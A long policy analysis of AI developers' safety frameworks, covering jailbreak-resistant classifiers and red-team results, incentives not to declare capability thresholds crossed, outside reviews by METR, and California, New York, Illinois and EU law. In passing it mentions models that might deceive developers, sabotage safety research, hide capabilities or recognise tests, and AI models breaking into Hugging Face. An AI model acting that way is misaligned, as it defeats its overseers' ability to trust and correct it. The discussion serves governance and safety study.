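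In the repair described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the old arrangement with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers then tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, roughly half the rate.

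The new classifier cost about 50 percent more to run, so the next changes aimed to reduce that cost. A cheap first stage now screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive second stage. Part of the screening uses simple detectors that read the model's internal activity, which the computer has to calculate anyway. The finished system costs about a fortieth as much as the single classifier and flags one request in 2,000. If the old design in these tests cost about as much as the original, the extra computing has fallen from 23 percent to around 1 percent. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that drew out all eight answers in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

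Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, however, that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Habryka doubts that this matters much. He guessed that about ten hours' work would jailbreak any model, which is too little to stop someone seriously trying to build a weapon. His example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters did not cover at the time. One of the testers behind that example replied that they had later found a way past the biological filters too, in something like 40 person-hours, and that it stopped working after they reported it. Forty hours is still not much for a determined group. A better argument for the filters is that the company has many chances to notice someone who needs many attempts to find a jailbreak.

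Automation is now reducing the effort an attacker needs. In October 2026, Anthropic compared its automated attack system with the best entries from its bug bounty, using eight questions against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic rightly counts this as a success for its testing, because it can now find weaknesses faster than outsiders do. The result also suggests how quickly a well-equipped attacker could work.

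Anthropic says it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics was worth the effort it took. But the requirement clearly produced that resistance, and outsiders can measure it. Anthropic says some other companies have since added similar filters for biological weapons.

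### Security under ASL-3 and ASL-4

Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. The ASL-3 requirement led Anthropic to build up its security team faster, which he thinks was good. It also focused the team on protecting model weights, and especially on limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He considers the limit a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small repairs that help against many kinds of attacks. Staff disagreement over what ASL-3 security meant was also a problem.

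The urgency disappeared with ASL-4, whose goals he calls "daunting and abstract". Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could keep improving security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Neither response is what people mean when they say that a distant tier sets a direction.

Karnofsky describes a further problem, which people who make the argument from direction usually leave out. If Anthropic had declared that a model was over one of the upper thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. Even so, a control that was out of reach seems to have put pressure on the tests meant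 to show when the company needed it.

He concludes from the three cases that the best forcing function sets "an ambitious but achievable target", and that the target should be clearly worth more than the other things the same people could be doing. He compares this to running, where he would finish a race faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

This is one insider's testimony. Karnofsky led the policy rewrite that his conclusion supports, and he published his account on the day the new version came out. Anthropic's official account matches his on the classifiers but isn't independent, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy. His description of ASL-4 has some outside support, since the company never published a finished set of safeguards for it.

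The cases also differ in how specific the goals were. ASL-4 was both daunting and abstract. SL5 is at least as daunting, but RAND described it control by control, and a hundred specialists found something to work on. So the urgency at Anthropic may have faded because staff had no text to work from, in which case the remedy would be to write out the tier's controls rather than drop the tier.

The comparison is imperfect because the members of the Task Force chose to work on SL5, while a company's security team has to weigh it against repairs it could finish this month. Both faults probably mattered, but three cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

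### Who decides what is achievable

The most obvious objection to Karnofsky's condition is that the developer decides whether a target is achievable and also bears the burden of meeting it. In the discussion of his post, a critic made a version of this point about the pressure Karnofsky had described. The critic argued that if the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate the danger, that was a reason to doubt the company could govern itself, yet it had responded by committing to less. Karnofsky replied that he had meant the ordinary psychological pressure not to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives, and that this was not a failure of governance.

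His reply is fair but limited, because it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic can now report that a model is dangerous without having to stop, which should make its reports more candid but also lets it go ahead with the model.

Outside experts don't entirely solve the problem, because they may have an interest in the opposite answer. Gekker and colleagues ranked partnerships between governments and AI companies sixth in importance among their security priorities, arguing that these would allow protections no single organisation could achieve. They disclose that three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and could benefit if others adopted the recommendations.

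A sincere judgement of feasibility can also be wrong. Karnofsky says that strong resistance to jailbreaks was achievable, "at least, it turned out". Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and the classifier method 16 months later, in January 2025. In 2023 a cautious reviewer could reasonably have called jailbreak resistance a research-stage control and left it out, and Anthropic would have lost its best example of a forcing function. Anthropic's May 2026 doubts about isolated networks also look premature after October.

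Other goals that looked out of reach are still out of reach. Nothing so far has shown Habryka to be wrong about protecting weights from states. A developer that applies the achievability condition strictly will therefore leave out some controls that would have worked, while ignoring the condition will lead it to commit to some controls that will never work. The first mistake is harder to notice because if a company never builds a classifier, nobody can see that it would have worked.

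Modest goals with deadlines do not fully solve the problem either. Anthropic met its target for automated testing, but in October it retired its main alignment goal after admitting that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it originally intended.

### Whether governments still feel the pressure

Another reply to Karnofsky is that some controls are achievable only with a government's help, so a developer that drops them as unachievable loses its best reason to ask for that help. Anthropic expected from the start that it might be unable to implement some of the higher-level protections alone. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the danger would be clear and governments would help.

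Karnofsky accepts that regulators might conclude from the 2026 rewrite that companies do not plan to act on their statements about safety, or that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true and sees little value in hiding them. His experience of policy discussions also counts against the idea that naming a control makes it easier to pass a law requiring it. He reports that officials care a great deal about what is feasible, and that it is much easier to require something developers already do.

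Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes competition between companies in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he says, those companies took much more interest in the practice. Practices spread this way when a company is visibly following them, so a control that exists only in an upper tier gives recruits little to cite.

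Anthropic has kept pressing governments since it gave up the old requirement. In June it published a framework asking them to make developers test their most capable models, bring in outside evaluators and disclose risks. In November Amodei went further and called for slowing AI development by "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). His proposal is close to the if-then commitment Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to all developers. Such a law would need someone to specify which improvements each threshold requires, and Anthropic has never done this for the highest thresholds.

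Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. So a company will sometimes delay training for the sake of security even when no listed control requires it, though people at Anthropic had by then spent three years discussing the need for security. Six weeks is also much shorter than the years it takes to develop a new chip or construct a secure building.

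### When a listed control misleads

The argument from honesty is weakened by the fact that a listed control can mislead readers as badly as a missing one. Habryka recalls conversations with people who thought the United States had to build powerful AI before China. When he answered that China would steal the weights, they would reply that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to being robust against such theft. Most of them were not security specialists. They had mistaken a goal that nobody knew how to reach for a protection that would be there when they needed it, and he believes that some of them made poor strategic decisions as a result.

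Whether listing a control that cannot yet be implemented is honest or misleading depends mostly on what the accompanying text says about its feasibility. RAND and Anthropic both told readers that the most capable models would need protection from states. RAND published its SL5 list with a warning that this level of protection was not yet possible, whereas Anthropic in 2025 called its unwritten safeguards achievable.

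## When a claim of compliance cannot be refuted

In 2025 nobody outside Anthropic could refute the company's claim that its ASL-4 safeguards were achievable, because it had not written down what they were. A claim to have met a requirement is also unfalsifiable if no observation anyone could realistically make would show that the developer had failed.

A reader can test a requirement by asking what observation would show that the developer had failed to meet it, who could make that observation, and whether the developer would accept it as evidence of failure. The last question matters because a developer that has not defined failure in advance can answer any bad result by saying the requirement meant something else.

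A false claim of compliance, by contrast, can be found out. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of the same name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers that affected its protection against known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who had called that protection complete during those months would have been wrong, but Anthropic eventually found the gap and changed its risk rating. A company can also admit failure openly. When Anthropic postponed its "moonshot" security projects in May 2026, readers knew it would miss its date. People can act on both kinds of failure.

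### Impossible and untestable requirements

A claim of compliance can still be refuted when nobody can build the control it describes. SL5, for example, includes a device that holds a model's weights and never releases them. If a developer claimed to have one, an inspector could ask to see it. As long as the wording stays fixed, a developer is certain to fail a precise but impossible control, and the failure is easy to see.

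A developer may also be able to meet a requirement that nobody can test. OpenAI may well have "sufficiently minimized" the risk from Astra, but an outsider would struggle to show otherwise because the company decides what is sufficient.

Developers tend to replace a requirement they are certain to fail with one that cannot be tested when failing would hurt them and they control the wording. RAND can leave impossible controls in its lists because it loses nothing if no company meets them. Anthropic had promised to stop if it could not build the safeguards. It could stop, admit that it would not, or write ASL-4 so loosely that it was sure to pass. It dropped the promise. Mowshowitz could call this a broken promise only because the old wording was clear enough to show that Anthropic had not kept it.

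### How a requirement loses its test

A vague outcome is the simplest way to lose the test, but a developer can also lose it with wording that looks quite specific.

A duty to invest in research, like the one the draft SL5 standard attaches to attack-resistant detectors, is unusual because a developer can comply and prove it. The claim "we fund this research" misleads only when the developer reports it under the name of the control, so that readers think the detectors work.

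A claim of compliance can also be hard to refute when the developer judges whether its own protections are equivalent to someone else's. Williams and Freund explain that since February 2026, Anthropic has promised a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can match them at comparable cost. They think this is a valuable addition, and it may well raise standards, but Anthropic judges the evidence, the effectiveness and the cost. To show that it had broken the promise, a critic would need to know how well both companies protect their models, and companies keep much of that secret.

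A developer can also narrow the scope of a requirement shortly before it takes effect, as Anthropic did with its footnote on insiders in May 2025. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues leaves room for this from the start. Its strictest controls apply only to "covered models", and each organisation sets the capability thresholds that determine which models are covered. The rules for secure buildings also vary with the threat the organisation prioritises, so a company worried only about stolen weights could follow a different subset from one that also feared sabotage. This flexibility is practical because few models need SL5, but it means a company could follow every rule in the standard while setting its thresholds so that its most dangerous model isn't covered.

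Narrowing the scope does less damage if the developer publishes the change with a date, as Anthropic did, because readers can then compare the new claim with the old one. Readers have no similar check when the developer keeps the evidence secret. Someone with OpenAI's full Safeguards Report might be able to refute its claim about Astra, but readers of the published summary have to trust the company.

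### Thresholds that nobody declares crossed

An if-then commitment also gives the developer a way out that doesn't require revising the text. The developer breaks the commitment only if a model has crossed the capability threshold *and* the required controls are missing, so a developer with none of the controls still complies as long as its models are below the threshold. To show that such a developer is not complying, a critic has to prove that a model has crossed the threshold. That may take access to a version without safety training, an expensive trial, and a judgement about ambiguous results.

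A company has more reason to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold when it cannot implement the required controls. Suppose it would lose 100 units of whatever it values by failing to declare a crossing that had happened. If the controls are almost ready, declaring might mean a short delay and a loss of 10 units, so the company should declare once it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the model has crossed. If the controls would take a year to build, it might lose 80 units by declaring, and would wait until it was 80 percent sure. If nobody can build the controls, the pause has no end and the company might lose more than 100 units, in which case no amount of evidence would give it enough reason to declare.

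The evidence about the model is the same in each case, and only the consequences of the conclusion differ. A company that counted the harm to everyone else would set the loss from silence far above 100 and declare much sooner. Real companies don't decide this by arithmetic, but the staff who choose the tests, set the pass marks and interpret borderline results know what the company would lose from a positive finding.

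The "enormous amount of pressure" that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic fits this pattern. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explained that declaring a model over the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little public benefit. Yet he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

When tests cannot establish whether a risk is low or high, as happened with ASL-3, a reasonable person could defend a wide range of findings. A company could make ten such findings, each reasonable, and have all ten favor its own interests. No single finding would reveal the bias. An outsider could detect it only by comparing the company's findings with those of someone who had seen the same evidence and had no stake in the outcome.

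The cases where developers did move a model up a tier are consistent with this. Anthropic activated ASL-3, and OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical, when each believed it had adequate safeguards. In OpenAI's favour, it had already acted on its suspicion more than three weeks earlier.

Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. They note that the policy's exemption would have created a different bias, because to use it Anthropic would have wanted to argue that its own model added little to the risk, whether or not that was true. Karnofsky expected the 2026 version to make honesty easier, because an unwelcome conclusion would have less severe consequences.

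Anthropic's new policy does not usually require it to pause when a model crosses the threshold for AI research. In its next big threshold decision, in August 2026, the company concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but it was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version, which METR had access to and which was less definite. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and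 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Readers learned which side of the threshold Anthropic had chosen, but not how close its estimate was. This is only one decision, and Anthropic may have been right. Still, it suggests that even without the pause, there is some reason to prefer finding that the threshold has not been crossed, perhaps because announcing a crossing would attract attention.

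Stating the threshold as a doubling did help, because outsiders can at least see that they are arguing about a narrow gap. METR could not have reported that a model was 98.5 percent of the way to Anthropic's earlier threshold, which was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work.

### Three provisions put to the test

Provisions in the draft SL5 standard differ widely in what would show failure, who could observe it and whether the developer would accept it.

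Compliance with the hardware cap on outgoing data is the easiest to test. If more data leaves than the cap allows, the control has failed, and anyone the company gives access to the equipment can measure this. The NIST control on which the provision builds includes such tests, at a frequency each organisation chooses. A developer that had published its limit could hardly dispute the result.

Thiergart and colleagues ask only for a cap that makes theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales", and do not say how long that is. A company could install a hardware cap of 1 megabyte a second and truthfully report that it had one. At that rate, a thief could copy a 1-terabyte model in less than 12 days. Until somebody states how long a theft should take, an inspector could refute the claim that the cap works, but not the claim that it is low enough.

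When a detector must resist attackers, outside testers can refute a claim of compliance by finding one disguised attack that gets through. They can't confirm the claim, because they can't show that the detector will stop every future attack. Today's defences are certain to fail this requirement if it is read literally.

A claim of compliance becomes unfalsifiable when the developer disputes what an attack proves. The developer can reply that the testers had information a real attacker would lack, that it has since fixed the weakness, or that "resist" never meant "stop every attack". Any of these replies might be fair, so the argument could go on endlessly unless someone settles beforehand how much time and access the testers get and how many successful attacks count as a failure. The draft standard has no such rule, though Cunningham and colleagues did something similar for Anthropic's classifiers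 when they defined how much an attack had to extract before it counted as serious.

A claim to meet the definition of SL5 is the hardest to refute. A system at that level "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. Even a successful theft would not clearly refute the claim, because a defence that could plausibly have worked can still fail. The company might not even know about the theft, since such attackers are good at hiding their activity.

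No one can test the defence at full strength either, against an attacker with up to $1 billion to spend. Even if a company paid for ten independent attacks on that scale and all failed, it could say with 95 percent confidence only that such an attack would succeed less than about 26 percent of the time. To get that figure below 1 percent, it would need about 300 failed attacks in a row. Tests of single components are much cheaper and well worth doing, but they do not measure what happens when a patient attacker combines several weaknesses.

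Security requirements worded as outcomes are easier to test at lower levels. A large AI company could hire a team like the SL3 attacker, with ten professionals and a budget of $1 million. If the team stole the weights, the company would find it hard to keep claiming SL3. These requirements become untestable when the attacker is too large for anyone to imitate. This is most likely in the upper tiers, where developers also find it hardest to name a precise control they could meet.

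### What outside reviewers can add

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The company said some of its evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to examine that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

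This directly addresses the problem of secret evidence, and METR's earlier work shows how it can help with undeclared thresholds. In a 2025 review, METR received the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not passed its ASL-4 threshold for autonomy. This let an outsider check the company's finding, but only after the company had acted on it.

Reviewers can also reject an argument when they cannot refute its conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR did not conclude from this that the risk was high. But Anthropic's policy now recommends that developers make strong arguments instead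 of installing listed controls. A competent reader can judge whether an argument is strong even if nobody can measure the risk.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similarly divided verdict for METR that October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

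They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This matters for unfalsifiable compliance because if tests would give a "low" result whether or not the risk was low, that result is almost no evidence of low risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

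Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, so reviewers can say which step is weak. But many of the claims are matters of degree. For example, one kind of misalignment is said to be "somewhat unlikely", and no single observation would show that this was mistaken. The report also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, which is useful but does not solve this problem.

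Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks talk of verifying safety claims is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She would rather outside investigators form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists without a stake in any AI company could draw their own conclusions, and readers could tell thorough evaluators from lenient ones.

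She admits this has limits. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. The November review raised the same problem, and Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict on Anthropic's speed-up without the evidence behind it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence and staff to deliver an unwelcome verdict, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

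METR's record is better than this suggests. It published criticism of Anthropic in May, October and November 2026. The terms of its reviews have also improved. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For the November review, METR saw much more, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether redactions had affected its findings. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. None of these verdicts would have forced Anthropic to stop a model, and nobody knows whether a company would keep inviting an evaluator whose findings could force it to stop one.

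Formal checks of compliance are narrower still. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a third party reviews once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. Procedures such as publishing a report on time are easy to check, but a company could follow every one and still have weak safeguards. That version required an outside review of a risk report only if the model was "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic also judged that it had significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund conclude that the company is largely "grading its own homework", although it has sought more outside review than the policy required.

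### Obedience to the letter

Precise requirements would make claims of compliance easier to refute, but Karnofsky warns that when the people who must implement a safeguard think it is unreasonable, they may put great effort into meeting its letter and neglect its purpose. He calls this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He thinks it fair to worry that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning. But he now believes that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once assumed, and that policies that look frustratingly vague can have a large effect.

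His worry that the limit on outgoing data drew staff away from less impressive repairs is a good example. A precise control would probably have made this worse, because a team that has to meet a numerical target will focus on meeting it.

The objection is stronger against some numbers than others. A low output cap slows a theft whatever the developer's motives, so even grudging compliance provides some protection, whereas a high score on a fixed test may provide none. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

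Critics can also show more easily that a developer has obeyed only the letter of a rule than that it has failed to achieve a vague outcome. If a developer meets its output cap and neglects everything else, critics can check the cap and explain why it is not enough. When a developer promises only to make the risk acceptable, they first have to establish what it meant by "acceptable".

Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic suggests that publishing its reasoning can discipline a company somewhat, even without a fixed number. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the standard. He recalls that when staff later had to decide whether to exempt customers from the classifiers or change how the classifiers worked, people often objected that they would have to explain the change in the next update of the report.

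## Aspirational wording once frameworks have legal force

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. Since 1 January it has also risked a fine in California, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three states require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but none prescribes particular safeguards. The states therefore enforce rules that developers write themselves, and a statement that a developer meant as a hope can become a legal duty.

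### California's two offences

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. The law concerns dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

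A company with an ambitiously worded framework can be penalised for failing to comply with it or for making a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance. The penalty for either is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

The law exempts a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to comply has no such exemption, and none for controls that turn out to be impossible to implement.

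Suppose a developer promises that once its models reach some threshold, it will keep their weights in a device that never releases them, as SL5 requires. If a model crosses the threshold before such a device exists, the developer is in breach, even if it tried hard to comply and openly admits the failure. Suppose another developer promises only to reduce the risk of theft "sufficiently", and later announces that it has done so. The attorney general would have to prove that this developer failed to meet a standard it wrote itself. Even then, the announcement might be excused as sincere and reasonable.

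On a plain reading, common wordings of an ambitious control would have the following effects if a model had crossed the relevant threshold and the control did not exist.

| Wording | Breach of the framework? | Misleading statement? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will have this control in place" | Yes | Only if the company claims to have it |
| "We will reduce the risk to an acceptable level" | Hard to prove, because the company defines "acceptable" | Only if a claim of success was insincere or unreasonable |
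| "We aim to develop this control" | Not if the company is making an effort | Only if readers would think the control exists, or the aim is a pretence |
| "The industry should have this control" | No | Only if readers would think the company has it |
| Safeguards to be decided later | No, unless the framework also sets a deadline or a halt | Unlikely |

The $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and delaying a leading model by a few weeks would probably cost far more. The publicity of a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine does.

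SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. This could help especially with vague requirements, because the employees who applied a word like "sufficiently" can know what it meant inside the company, while an outsider cannot.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same two offences and good-faith exemption as California's law but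 raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for later violations.

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This difference could matter for upper tiers. An unmet control would be a breach or a misleading statement on the same terms in both states. But in New York, a developer that names a threshold and writes no safeguards for it has arguably not described in detail how it applies mitigations, and failing to publish a compliant framework is also an offence. OpenAI's Critical tier, which provides for a halt but has no written standard, seems open to this argument, though OpenAI could reply that halting until it has written the standard is how it handles the risk.

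New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, and the office may consider requiring developers to publish more information. It might use this power to find out which promised controls are missing.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first of the three state laws to require an annual independent audit. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to follow a framework and be audited. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. It must receive unredacted versions of the published documents and anything else it reasonably needs.

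The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describing any material deviations and the reasons for them. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Penalties are the same as in New York, and failing to commission an audit is itself an offence.

An outside auditor will have a legal duty to compare what a framework says about a research-stage control with what exists. If a promised control was missing and the gap was material, the auditor would have to record a deviation, and the developer could explain in the audit report that nobody can build the control. The report is a sensible place for that explanation, but the attorney general also receives the report, so the explanation would also be evidence of a breach. Audits are less useful for checking vague outcomes. If a framework promises "acceptable" risk, an auditor can check that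 the company followed its procedure for deciding what was acceptable, but has no independent standard by which to reject the answer.

### The European Code of Practice

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, and developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet them. Williams and Freund note that the Code's Safety and Security chapter makes the relevant parts of the Act concrete. Developers that sign the chapter agree to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. They also agree to set a security goal that names the attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to put suitable measures in place to meet it.

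The Code uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research and practice, which is a higher standard than what most companies do. The standard covers only things that exist, so a developer would not fall short for lacking a control nobody had invented, but it might for lacking one that a competitor had built. This suits research-stage controls better than California's rule does, because the duty grows as the technology advances. It is also harder to apply, since somebody has to decide where the forefront lies.

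The security goal is stricter. A developer that names the most capable state hackers as the attackers it will defend against has agreed to meet that goal, so it has a reason to name weaker ones. Missing the goal would not automatically break the Act, because the Code is only one way to comply, but it would make compliance harder to show. The Act also penalises misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

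### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having High cyberattack capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law because OpenAI had not implemented safeguards required by its own Preparedness Framework.

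Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes two readings of a passage on safeguards against a model that might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its capabilities. The Midas Project took the passage to require these safeguards for any model rated High for cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that they were needed only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

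OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

The second half of OpenAI's defence depends on measuring long-range autonomy, for which the company admits it has no definitive test. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. On OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would have to show that the model had an ability for which no accepted test exists.

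Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but a developer that only explains what the old text meant does not have to. This distinction will matter if developers can decide what a requirement means in the same week that they have to meet it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. California law had therefore led to a public complaint and a denial, but no official interpretation of the sentence.

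OpenAI wrote in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High and was treating it as High as a precaution. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker complaint. If a law makes every sentence in a stricter tier binding as soon as a company applies that tier, even on suspicion, the company's lawyers have a reason to advise waiting.

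The same question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of them "looks awfully like" it met the Critical criteria for cyberattack, and asked whether OpenAI would have Critical safeguards before going any further. The Midas Project's founder thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold. In August, OpenAI decided to continue some work on Astra. If the framework's "halt" had already begun, continuing arguably violated California law.

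### Why a developer might delete the sentence

These laws penalise a company for breaking its commitments but not for declining to make them, provided its framework covers the required subjects. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's demands as adopting a voluntary plan of your choice, being honest about it, and "changing it as needed". A developer that expects to miss a target can therefore remove it first and publish a justification afterwards.

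Suppose a company's framework included the draft SL5 standard's requirement that detectors "must resist adversarial bypass attacks". Its lawyers could replace that requirement with "we use automated detectors and work to improve them", which is easy to comply with because the company already does it. But readers would no longer learn that the most dangerous models will need detectors better than any that exist.

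The laws partly discourage this. Developers must describe how they incorporate recognised standards and best practices shared across the industry, so a mature version of the SL5 standard could one day be hard to leave out. They must also justify changes to their frameworks, so anyone who compares versions can see a deletion and the reason given for it. Neither rule stops a developer from writing a modest first framework, which has no earlier version to compare it with.

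There is little evidence that legal force has caused developers to cut ambitious text. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but Karnofsky had begun pressing for that rewrite seven months before California enacted the law, and Anthropic gave other reasons for it. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Those companies would have that excuse without any law, although the prospect of a fine could make it more tempting.

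### Anthropic's separate compliance document

Anthropic dealt with the problem by keeping two documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to explain how it would meet SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

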